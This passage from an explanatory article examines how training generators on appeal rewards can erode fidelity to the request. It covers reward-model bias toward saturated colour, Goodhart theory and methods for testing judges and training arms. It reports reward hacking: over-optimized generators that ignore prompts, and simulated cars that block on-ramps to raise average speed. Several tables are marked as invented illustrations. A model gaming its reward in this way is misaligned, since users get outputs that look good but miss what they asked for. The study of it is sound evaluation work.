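| PickScore | yes | 69.5% |
| HPS v2 | yes | 70.1% |
| HPSv3 | yes | 74.8% |

A score can agree with people's choices more often without being better at measuring fidelity. If people choose the prettier of two images despite a small error, a score has to rate that image higher to agree with them. HPSv3 has the highest agreement in this table, but it did worse than chance when Guo and colleagues tested it on prompts for deliberately unattractive images.

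Liu and colleagues say that their own reward model, DiNa-LRM, also tends to prefer attractive images that depart slightly from the prompt to plainer images that follow it exactly. Overall, its scores still rise as images match the prompt more closely. The researchers don't say how often the tendency changes a verdict, but they suspect that most similar reward models share it. They recommend using DiNa-LRM with a separate measure of prompt match.

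There is also evidence that people care more about the prompt than this suggests. In *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), people from ten countries rated 3,637 images of scenes such as weddings and family meals. Their overall ratings correlated more strongly with prompt match (0.68) than with image quality (0.45). Nayak and colleagues contrast this with earlier side-by-side comparisons, in which quality often dominated.

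The rating form may explain part of the difference. Raters first rated prompt match, marked the words that were missing from the image and explained what was wrong. They then rated stereotypes, quality and the image overall. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that this order would make prompt match count for more. Even so, quality seems to have mattered. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large followed prompts slightly better than Flux but had the lowest overall rating of the four generators tested, probably because its images looked worse and contained more stereotypes.

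### Guidance strength and saturated colour

A common setting in image generators shows how easily a preference score can rise. A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing a little at each step. With classifier-free guidance, it predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. It then exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = prediction without prompt + ω × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

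The guidance strength, ω, sets how far the model exaggerates the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt. If the predictions at one point in the image are 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the model uses 0.3 when ω is 1, 0.75 when ω is 5.5 and 2.2 when ω is 20. Stronger guidance pushes the image towards the prompt, but too much produces garish colours and visible flaws.

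*Guidance Matters* (2026) shows that HPS v2 and ImageReward scores rise as guidance gets stronger, even when the images start to look worse. For "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPS v2 score rose from 31.45 at a guidance strength of 5.5 to 32.60 at 20. The LAION aesthetic score didn't rise in the same way. PickScore didn't rise steadily in the main test, but it showed some preference for stronger guidance in others.

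Saturated colour seems to be part of the reason. The researchers changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs. HPS v2 and ImageReward scores each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, which a better match to the prompt can't explain.

Better prompt match probably explains some of the rise in the score for generated images. Stable Diffusion XL scored 55.8% on GenEval at a strength of 5.5 and between 56.1% and 59.6% at eight higher strengths. People also tend to enjoy vivid colour, so a score that rewards it may track appeal correctly, at least until the image becomes garish. But it is a mistake to treat the whole rise as evidence that the generator follows prompts better.

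The researchers also invented a guidance method to show how misleading these scores can be. It blanks out half of the prompt at random and steers the image away from what the blanked prompt would produce. On one large set of prompts, its images scored higher on HPS v2 than those made with ordinary guidance 67% of the time. But the method had in effect raised the guidance strength from 5.5 to about 8.3, and against ordinary guidance at that strength, its win rate fell to 47%. The win rate of Z-Sampling, the best of the established methods, fell from 91% to 72%, so its advantage did not come only from stronger guidance.

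### Collecting the two measures

The evaluator should use different raters for appeal and fidelity, because a person who rates both is likely to let one judgment affect the other. Raters shouldn't know which system made an output, and the evaluator should vary the order in which outputs appear.

Fidelity raters see the request and judge one requirement at a time, and they never say which output they prefer. With a summary, they can check each claim separately against the source, which removes some of the confident tone that misled Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers. Raters also need enough time, and three minutes was too short for many of the judgments in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Showing them the relevant part of a long source helps.

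The appeal raters see the outputs without the request and say which they like better. This is easy with images, but some text replies make little sense alone, so raters may need a neutral label such as "advice on packing for a hospital stay" that leaves out the word limit. The appeal rating then misses the satisfaction of getting what one asked for, but the fidelity rating already covers that. An evaluator who wants to know which system users would choose can show another group the request along with the outputs, ask which output they prefer, and report the result as overall preference.

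Length and formatting can also affect appeal. If one system writes longer replies, the evaluator can compare the systems on all pairs of replies, then on only the pairs with similar length and formatting. The first comparison measures how much more people like the system's usual output, and the second measures how much of that preference remains without the difference in style. Both results are worth reporting because training may have raised appeal mainly by making replies longer.

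A language model can replace either group of human raters if it is given only the information that group receives. For images, the LAION aesthetic score can replace the appeal raters, although it may not match their judgments of beauty.

### Testing the judge with planted errors

Before trusting a human or model judge of fidelity, the evaluator should check whether attractive but wrong outputs can fool it. Hosking and colleagues ran a simple version of this test by pairing replies with the wrong requests, but such mismatches are easy to spot. In a harder test, the judge compares an attractive output containing one small planted error with a plain, correct one.

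Take the short report on the migraine trial, which found no improvement in sleep. The evaluator writes four summaries of 17 words each:

| | Right | Wrong about sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The trial lasted 12 weeks. The drug prevented migraines in some patients. It did not improve sleep. | The trial lasted 12 weeks. The drug prevented migraines in some patients. It did also improve sleep. |
| Attractive | Across 12 weeks, the drug spared some patients their migraines, though it brought no better nights' sleep. | Across 12 weeks, the drug spared some patients their migraines and gave them better nights' sleep too. |

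People who haven't seen the report should first confirm that they like the attractive versions better. The evaluator then does the same for 50 requests and tests two judges. One judge says which summary is better overall. The other checks each requirement, and the evaluator counts the summary that meets more of them as its choice. These invented results show how often each judge chose the right summary:

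| Pair | Overall judge | Requirement judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Both attractive | 44 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Plain right, attractive wrong | 31 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Attractive right, plain wrong | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The judges appear equally accurate when the summaries have the same style. But the overall judge is right 98% of the time when the better-looking summary is correct and only 62% of the time when that summary is wrong.

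The Bradley–Terry formula can express the strength of this bias. Let F be the pull of being right and A the pull of being attractive. The judge's chance of choosing the right summary is σ(F + A) if that summary is the attractive one and σ(F − A) if it is the plain one. Turning each share p back into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), gives

F + A = ln(49 / 1) = 3.89 and F − A = ln(31 / 19) = 0.49.

For the overall judge, F is therefore 2.19 and A is 1.70, so an attractive style makes up for more than three quarters of a factual error. For the requirement judge, F is 2.22 and A is 0.22, so style makes up for only about a tenth.

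This bias could ruin a comparison between systems. Suppose two systems are equally faithful, but one writes in the attractive style and the other in the plain one. The overall judge would prefer the attractive system σ(1.70), or 85%, of the time, while the requirement judge would prefer it about 56% of the time. An evaluator who took the 85% for a fidelity score would wrongly report a large improvement in fidelity.

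Fifty requests are enough to detect a bias as large as the overall judge's, but the requirement judge's 62% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so its small bias could easily be chance. Measuring that bias would take several hundred requests.

The same outputs can test the appeal judge, which isn't given the report. It should choose the attractive version about as often when that version is wrong as when it is right. If it doesn't, some of the planted errors are probably obvious without the report and are lowering the appeal ratings.

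For images, the evaluator can make an attractive version by raising the saturation, which leaves the number and position of the objects unchanged. This won't work for a prompt that asks for muted colours, because the higher saturation would be an error too. The planted errors should also resemble the systems' real mistakes, since a judge that detects a missing sofa may still overlook a third dog when the prompt asked for two.

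## Designing a comparison that can show crowding out

Researchers need a matched control to show that optimizing for appeal caused a loss of fidelity. Theory helps them design the comparison because it predicts a loss under some conditions and a gain under others.

### A goal that the target leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a machine that optimizes a target covering only J of them (J < L). The person wants more of every attribute, but the attributes draw on shared resources, so at some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

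Their Theorem 1 applies to any continuous target that rises whenever one of its J attributes rises. If optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the target, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

For example, suppose appeal A and fidelity F are both at least 0 and must satisfy A² + F² ≤ 100. A system starts with A = 2 and F ≈ 9.8, and its user values the two equally, so their total value is about 11.8. Optimizing appeal alone first raises the total to about 14.1, when A and F are both about 7.1, then lowers it to 10, when A = 10 and F = 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find a similar rise and fall in an example about recommending online content, where the designer cares about ad revenue, quality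 of engagement, diversity and community well-being but includes only two of them in the target.

Theorem 1 doesn't imply that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it "may not even be suboptimal", since the gain may be worth the loss. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the person is sure to end up worse off. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

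Economists had studied a similar problem in pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus may draw effort away from what the tests leave out. If the teacher doesn't mind risk and puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus for a unit of effort on the measured task is

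bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task is worth to the employer. C₂₂ is how fast the teacher's cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the teacher does more of that task. C₁₂ is how fast that same cost rises as the teacher does more of the measured task. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ / C₂₂ is 0.5, the tasks compete and the best bonus is 0.5. If the ratio is −0.5, work on one task makes the other easier and the best bonus is 1.5.

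In the most extreme case, Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a building contractor whose client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it. Each hour spent on speed is taken from care, and the job is worthless without care. Any bonus for speed would draw all the contractor's attention away from care, so the client does better to pay a fixed fee with no bonus.

A language model's outputs have limits, so appeal and fidelity can compete, depending on the request. In a fifty-word summary, a warm opening leaves fewer words for the side effects. But drawing a dog brown instead of black doesn't make a picture less beautiful.

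### When the theory predicts no loss

The most important exception is a target that already rewards fidelity, because optimizing for it can raise fidelity in a weak system even though it lowers fidelity in a strong one. For example, if the target is the simplified preference score used earlier, 0.7 × appeal + 0.3 × fidelity, and the limit is still A² + F² ≤ 100, the score is highest at A = 9.2 and F = 3.9. A system that started with a fidelity of 9.8 loses more than half of it in reaching that point. A poorly trained system that started well inside the limit, with A = 3 and F = 2, nearly doubles its fidelity.

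Theorem 1 applies directly only to targets that ignore the request, such as the LAION aesthetic score. Most preference scores reward fidelity to some extent, so the theorem does not apply directly to them.

The theorem also describes the end point of optimization, but developers usually stop training long before reaching it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, keeping the omitted attributes fixed prevents over-optimization, and updating the target often enough can also prevent it. A KL penalty is less selective because it discourages all change, including changes that would improve fidelity.

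### What best-of-n selection should do

For best-of-n selection, theory can predict more exactly what choosing the most appealing output does to fidelity. Let A be an output's appeal and F its fidelity, both measured in standard deviations from the average for the same request. If A and F are jointly normal with correlation r, then

F = rA + √(1 − r²) × Z,

where Z has a mean of zero and is independent of A. Choosing the output with the highest A doesn't affect Z, which still averages zero. If mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, then

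expected change in fidelity = r × mₙ.

| Outputs drawn (n) | mₙ | Change if r = 0.3 | Change if r = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | +0.31 | −0.21 |
| 16 | 1.77 | +0.53 | −0.35 |
| 32 | 2.07 | +0.62 | −0.41 |

If checklist scores for one request have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, choosing the most appealing of 16 outputs raises fidelity by about 8 points when the correlation between appeal and fidelity (r) is 0.3, and lowers it by about 5 points when r is −0.2. Choosing from 32 outputs instead makes the rise or fall only about one point larger.

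Selecting on a preference score changes the result. With the weights from the earlier example, the score's correlation with fidelity is

(0.7r + 0.3) / √(0.7² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × r).

For r = −0.2 this is 0.23, so choosing the best of 16 raises fidelity by 0.40 standard deviations, even though the more attractive outputs tend to be less faithful. Fidelity falls only if r is below −0.43, so selecting by a preference score can still raise fidelity when appeal and fidelity conflict mildly.

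An evaluator can estimate r, the correlation between appeal and fidelity, before any training by scoring a batch of outputs for each request. The correlation has to be calculated among outputs for the same request. Across requests, appeal and fidelity may rise together just because easy requests produce outputs that are both attractive and correct, and that correlation doesn't help predict the effect of choosing among sixteen outputs for one request.

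The normal model also assumes that the relation between appeal and fidelity is the same for extreme outputs as for ordinary ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study strong selection on a target that equals the true goal plus an error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger, although its correlation with the target fades among the highest scorers. In another of their examples, very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur when the goal is low, so strong selection drives the goal to its minimum.

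Selection can fail even without such extreme errors. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a score is right on average at every level of quality, but it is noisy for middling outputs and exact for very good and very bad ones. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to middling outputs that happened to be scored too high, so strong enough selection brings expected quality back to the average.

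*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows how such a correlation can break down under training. In a traffic simulator, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive normally. When the researchers trained some cars to raise the average speed, those cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while the cars behind them waited. The researchers also trained a language model on a small reward model's score and used a larger reward model's score as the true goal. Without a penalty for departing from the initial model's behavior, the true score fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best KL penalty they tried, it rose to 16.81. A correlation measured on ordinary outputs therefore predicts the effects of mild selection better than those of long training, so an experiment needs to test strong optimization pressure directly.

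### Setting up the arms

An experiment's arms are the versions of the system it compares. All the arms should start as copies of the same model and train on the same requests for the same number of steps, with only the reward differing between them.

One arm trains on the appeal reward. Comparing it only with the original model would wrongly attribute to appeal any changes, good or bad, that extra training causes by itself, and these can be large. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on random rewards raised the score of a math model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 test, compared with 29.1 points for training on correct rewards. The gain from random rewards did not carry over to the Llama and OLMo2 models and mostly vanished on a newer test, and researchers still disagree about its cause. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests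 that the prompts can elicit useful behaviour the model is already capable of, which some random updates then reinforce.

A control arm therefore needs training without an appeal reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defines a random reward as 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of the prompt or output. For a study of appeal, shuffling the appeal scores among the outputs for each request may be better, because it keeps the spread of scores but breaks their link with appeal. The equivalent for DPO is to pick the preferred output in each pair at random, and for best-of-n selection it is to deliver one of the n outputs at random. If the appeal arm learns from attractive example texts, the control can learn from plain ones of similar length, much as Shi and colleagues used neutral-tone training to question the harm attributed to warmth.

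It is still worth keeping an untouched copy of the original model, because an appeal arm can fall behind its control arm either because it got worse or because the control arm got better. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) used untouched copies to resolve a similar ambiguity. One copy of a model was trained on rewards that depended on its own actions, and another on uninformative rewards. The first gained 3.24 points more on the test tasks, which could have meant that control over the rewards helped or that the lack of it did harm. The copies trained on uninformative rewards did no worse than copies with no reward training, so the difference came mostly from the benefit of having control over the rewards.

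The appeal arm should run at several levels of pressure, such as n = 4, 16 and 64 or several values of β, because a single level can't show whether fidelity is still rising or has begun to fall. The evaluator also has to measure appeal at each level, because an arm whose appeal did not rise can't show how raising appeal affects fidelity.

When the arms use different training methods, the evaluator should also compare them at equal appeal. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods of training Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its LAION aesthetic score. Two methods reached almost the same aesthetic score, 7.80 and 7.87, but scored −1.69 and 1.14 on ImageReward, which takes the prompt into account and was not used in training. The loss of faithfulness therefore depended heavily on the training method.

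### Choosing the requests and the fidelity score

The test should include both ordinary requests and requests for things people tend to dislike. The second group might include Guo and colleagues' dim street with a faded bus, a blunt reply of at most fifty words, or a summary of a trial that found no benefit. Crowding out is most likely to appear with these requests, and the ordinary ones show whether it matters in everyday use. The evaluator should use requests that did not appear in training and report the two groups separately.

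Nobody should use the fidelity score to train any arm or to choose which version of an arm to keep, because the training could then over-optimize that score too. For the same reason, the score and the appeal reward should not share an underlying model. People should also check a sample of outputs from every arm.

### Testing the difference

Because all the arms answer the same requests, the evaluator can compare them request by request. Suppose there are 300 requests, and an output passes if it meets every requirement. These invented results compare the appeal arm with its control:

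| | Appeal arm passes | Appeal arm fails |
|---|---|---|
| Control passes | 165 | 45 |
| Control fails | 18 | 72 |

The control passes 210 of the 300 requests (70%), and the appeal arm passes 183 (61%). The appeal arm fails 45 requests that the control passes, and it passes 18 that the control fails.

McNemar's test asks whether a split this uneven could easily be chance. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, it uses only the requests on which the two arms disagree, because the others carry no information about a difference. If b is the number of new failures and c the number of new passes, the statistic with its usual correction is

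χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (27 − 1)² / 63 = 10.7.

If the arms were equally likely to win each disagreement, a value this large would occur about once in a thousand experiments. When there are few disagreements, the exact version of the test in *MameLoshnLM* (2026) is safer. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss and calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven.

The evaluator should also report the size of the loss, which is 27 / 300, or 9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error for N requests is

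1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N = 5.1 points,

so the loss is probably between about 4 and 14 points. Treating the two arms as unrelated samples would widen the range to between 1 and 17 points, because the calculation would then ignore that some requests are hard for both arms. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation wherever it is practicable. For scores on a scale, such as the share of requirements met, the evaluator can use a paired t-test on the differences.

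The overall result may hide where the loss occurs. Suppose half of the 300 requests are ordinary, and these produce 12 new failures and 12 new passes. The other half involve a conflict between appeal and what was asked, and these produce 33 new failures and 6 new passes. The appeal arm then loses nothing on the ordinary requests and 18 points on the others, which averages to a loss of 9 points overall.

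Testing several levels of pressure on two groups of requests produces many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. The simplest protection is to name one main comparison in advance and correct the rest for the number of comparisons made. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026), for example, applies a joint correction to 408 comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends analysing all the language models in a single statistical model that accounts for differences in question difficulty.

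McNemar's test shows whether these two trained models differ, but a second training run with the same reward might give a different result. The evaluator should therefore train both arms several times. The study of control over rewards used eight starting models, and the copy with control beat its partner in all eight pairs. If neither arm had an advantage, the same arm would win all eight pairs less than 1% of the time.

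### Four possible results

Provided that appeal rose, the comparison can come out in four main ways.

| Result | Fidelity of the appeal arm, compared with the control | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gain | Higher | The appeal reward also favours fidelity |
| No difference | About equal, with a small margin of error | Appeal had no measurable cost at the levels tested |
| Late loss | Equal or higher under mild pressure, lower under strong pressure | Crowding out through over-optimization, which milder training may avoid |
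| Steady loss | Lower at every level, and more so as pressure rises | Crowding out through a direct conflict between appeal and the request |

The control matters most when fidelity falls in both arms. If both lose eight points, the comparison shows no difference from rewarding appeal, because training lowered fidelity by the same amount with or without that reward.

A system can also improve on its starting point and still show crowding out. Suppose the original model passes 70% of requests, the control 78% and the appeal arm 74%. The appeal arm has improved, but by four percentage points less than it would have with the same amount of training and no appeal reward. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, because they count it only when a system falls below the model it started from.

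A finding of no difference needs a small margin of error. With 30 new failures and 27 new passes on 300 requests, the estimated loss is one point, but the true change could plausibly be anything from a six-point loss to a four-point gain. An evaluator who considers a five-point loss serious would need more requests to rule one out.

The remedy depends on whether fidelity falls only late in training or steadily throughout. If it falls late, the developer can stop training earlier or strengthen the KL penalty. If it falls steadily, those changes only make the loss smaller, so the developer has to add fidelity to the reward or remove the conflict, for instance by allowing a longer summary.

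### A worked example from 2024

An older experiment shows how to read a published comparison that has only some of these parts. In *PRDP* (2024), Deng, Wang and colleagues introduced a training method for image generators. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, now long out of date, to raise the LAION aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. They used their own method, PRDP, with three strengths of KL penalty, and an earlier method, DDPO, with no penalty. They then measured HPSv2 and PickScore, which take the prompt into account and were not used in this training.

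| Generator | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO, no KL penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

With DDPO, the aesthetic score rose by about four points while HPSv2 and PickScore both fell. Deng and colleagues report that the generator produced similar images regardless of the prompt. PRDP with the weakest penalty had the same problem. With the strongest penalty, the aesthetic score rose almost half as much as it did with DDPO, and neither of the other scores fell.

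The three PRDP rows give the clearest evidence about pressure because they differ only in β, while the DDPO row also differs in algorithm. The loss appears to come late, with no fall under mild pressure and a clear one under strong pressure. This fits Theorem 1, since the aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt. At the middle setting, HPSv2 was slightly below the original model's score and PickScore slightly above it, so where the loss begins depends on which of these two scores is used.

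HPSv2 is an imperfect measure of fidelity because it also reflects how much people like an image. When it falls while the aesthetic score rises, a gain in beauty can't explain the fall. But it may fall because the images look strange, even if they show the right animal. The steady HPSv2 score at β = 10 is weaker evidence that fidelity was maintained than it seems, because prettier images could have raised the score enough to offset a small loss of fidelity.

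The experiment also had no control arm trained without an appeal reward, and it tested the generators on their training prompts. The missing control matters little for the extreme result, because training without an appeal reward seems unlikely to make a generator draw nearly the same image for "cat" and "butterfly". It matters more for small differences, such as those at β = 1. Asking whether each image shows the named animal would have measured fidelity more directly than either score.

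## What optimizing for appeal has done to image generators

Training image generators for appeal has lowered fidelity to the prompt in some published experiments and raised it in others. The aesthetic score in the 2024 experiment did not account for the prompt, so it is unsurprising that optimizing strongly for that score reduced fidelity. Preference reward models do account for the prompt, so training with them could in theory raise or lower fidelity. Results have varied with the generator and the training method, and the clearest losses have come from prompts for images that most people would find unattractive.

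### Training one generator on different rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a model that can interpret and generate images, on the same prompts with different rewards. One run used HPS, a preference reward model. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector, to reward images that contain what the prompt names. A third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and a fourth combined HPS with the detector. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, during which the researchers tracked eight scores.

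Training on a single reward mostly improved the scores closest to that reward. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but clearly lowered the detector and ORM scores, and training on the detector or ORM did the reverse. Training on HPS also produced vivid, oversaturated scenes, while training on the detector produced plain ones with the objects in the middle. The HPS run became unstable, and its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

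A separate benchmark, WISE, complicates the straightforward trade-off between beauty and accuracy that these curves suggest. Its prompts describe things indirectly, so the generator needs some general knowledge. For example, it should draw mooncakes for "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival". GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. Hong and colleagues tested two sizes of Janus-Pro, with about one billion and seven billion parameters.

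| Reward used in training | Small model: consistency | Small model: aesthetic | Large model: consistency | Large model: aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.242 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.653 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.598 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.676 |

Training on HPS raised the small model's consistency from 0.242 to 0.296, slightly more than training on the detector did, but lowered the large model's from 0.434 to 0.416. Results were similar on another benchmark, which uses fine-tuned language models as judges. After HPS training, the small model's score for prompt match barely changed (0.506 before, 0.507 after), and the large model's fell from 0.542 to 0.521.

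This is roughly what theory predicts for weak and strong generators when the reward includes some fidelity, though two models provide little evidence for it. None of the runs used a random reward, so some of the small model's gain may have come from extra training regardless of the reward. GPT-4o may also have given prettier images higher consistency scores.

The detector run is still a useful comparison because it used the same starting model and prompts. On the second benchmark, the HPS-trained generator scored lower than the detector-trained one at both sizes, by 0.030 and 0.037. Developers who trained only for appeal would therefore have missed a gain in fidelity that the same kind of training could have produced, even in the small model, where training for appeal didn't reduce fidelity.

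Combining the detector and HPS rewards worked better than using either alone. In the large model, the combination gave higher consistency than the detector and a higher aesthetic score than HPS. This result is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between appeal and fidelity. But when Hong and colleagues looked at the images, they still found many of them oversaturated and unrealistic.

### Distorted objects that the rewards miss

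All four runs produced warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one image, a human body merged with a bear's head. Some of these artifacts only reduce the image's quality, but others also fail to follow the request, since a user who asked for a person and a bear has received neither.

The rewards did little to discourage artifacts. In a test with 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with an artifact, HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, and the LAION aesthetic score did in 42%. The detector and ORM each gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS scored the flawed image 0.299 and the clean one 0.280, and the detector gave both the maximum score.

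Hong and colleagues therefore built an extra reward from about 200 labelled images. They used the images to refine an instruction that asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unintended artifacts. If p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities of its two answers, the reward is

artifact reward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

The artifact reward picked the clean image in 80% of pairs. Adding it to HPS training in the large model raised realism on WISE from 0.475 to 0.661 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.653 to 0.582. Consistency recovered only from 0.416 to 0.426, still below the original model's 0.434, whereas adding the detector had raised it to 0.478. The artifact reward thus mainly improves realism, and a developer who wants images to be faithful to the request still has to reward faithfulness directly.

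Benchmark labels can obscure this difference. The artifact reward raised the large model's "faithfulness" score on the EvalAlign benchmark from 0.854 to 1.068, but there the term covers agreement with reality as well as with the prompt.

### The same reward with different training methods

How developers train on a preference reward can matter as much as the reward itself. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) used several methods to train the generator FLUX.1-dev on the same reward model, HPSv2.1. They measured prompt match with GenEval, and trained annotators rated images for 500 prompts.

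| Training method | HPSv2.1 score | GenEval | Rated excellent for aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 67.8% | 9.8% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 63.6% | 9.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 58.5% | 8.5% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 66.5% | 40.5% |

DanceGRPO raised the preference score but lowered the GenEval score by nine points, and the annotators did not rate its images excellent any more often. The generator had over-optimized the preference score and lost fidelity without gaining appeal. Shen and colleagues' method, SRPO, did not change the preference score, but the annotators rated its images excellent four times as often, and the GenEval score fell by only 1.3 points.

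SRPO scores each image twice with the same reward model. One score uses the prompt with words for a wanted look added, such as "realistic photo", and the other uses the prompt with words for an unwanted look. Training raises the difference:

reward = r(image, prompt + wanted look) − r(image, prompt + unwanted look).

Saturated colour that lifts the score whatever the prompt says should raise both terms about equally, so it mostly cancels out.

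The nine-point loss may be somewhat overstated. GenEval's detector tends to reject correct images in unfamiliar styles, and DanceGRPO gave its images a glossy finish with bright edges. Still, anyone who had tested only DanceGRPO would have blamed the reward for a loss that came largely from the training method.

### Asking for unattractive images

Besides reward models, Guo and colleagues tested ten image generators on their 300 captions and on versions of those captions rewritten to describe unattractive images. Each rewritten prompt included two to four qualities that people usually rate lower, such as dull colour, poor lighting or a gloomy mood. Several of the generators were copies of another in the test, trained further to produce attractive images or to follow prompts.

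The table gives average HPSv3 scores for both sets of images, measured against the ordinary caption. HPSv3 here measures conventional beauty, so a generator that followed the new prompt should score much lower in the second column. The last column shows how well the image matches the new prompt, as scored by BLIP, an image-and-text model with no preference training.

| Generator | Beauty, ordinary prompt | Beauty, unattractive prompt | Match to unattractive prompt |
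|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 0.893 |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 13.9 | 12.8 | 0.813 |
| Flux Krea (tuned to one team's taste) | 12.1 | 7.7 | 0.950 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 0.938 |
| The same, trained on GenEval | 11.5 | 6.6 | 0.958 |
| The same, trained on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 0.942 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 0.957 |

DanceFlux did worst. Its "unattractive" images scored higher for beauty than Flux Dev's ordinary ones. When a language model judged which of each generator's two images better fitted the new prompt, it chose the DanceFlux image made from that prompt only about 36% of the time. This success rate was far below Flux Dev's (p < 10⁻¹⁰). Playground, a version of Stable Diffusion XL tuned for looks, also had a significantly lower success rate than the original model.

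Guo and colleagues tested facial expressions with 30 neutral prompts, each with a blank for an emotion, and used BLIP to score how clearly each face showed the requested emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces, 0.27 for angry ones and 0.36 for sad ones. Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for each, using the same random seeds. DanceFlux could therefore draw expressive faces, but it often drew neutral or cheerful ones when the prompt asked for anger or sadness.

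### Evidence against a general law

The version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore is an exception to the pattern. Its images for the unattractive prompts were much prettier than the original model's, but its success rate did not fall significantly (p = 0.57), and its match score was almost unchanged. This is one of the better-controlled comparisons in the study, because the version trained on GenEval started from the same model and used the same training method.

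The lack of a significant fall is weaker evidence than it seems, because an image counted as a success if it fitted the new prompt even slightly better than the ordinary image did. A generator asked for a badly lit kitchen could pass with one that was only slightly dim. The training may have weakened the requested effect without removing it, which would explain why the beauty score dropped by 2.8 points between the two prompts instead of 5.2.

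Ordinary images from Google's Nano Banana scored about as high for beauty as Flux Dev's, and its deliberately unattractive ones scored far lower than any other generator's. Google has not released the model, so its training can't be compared with a control, but the results show that a system can make attractive images by default and unattractive ones on request. Flux Krea, an open model, shows something similar. Its developers tuned it for looks, but started from a less processed model and aimed for their own taste, partly to avoid the glossy finish typical of AI images.

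### What the reward models favour

The reward models likely explain the difference between DanceFlux and the PickScore version. When Guo and colleagues tested reward models on these prompts, PickScore chose the better-fitting image in 85% of pairs, while HPSv2.1, part of the reward for DanceFlux, did so in only 57%. The generator trained on PickScore, the more accurate reward model, kept its success rate. This link is only plausible, because the two generators also differed in their starting model and training method.

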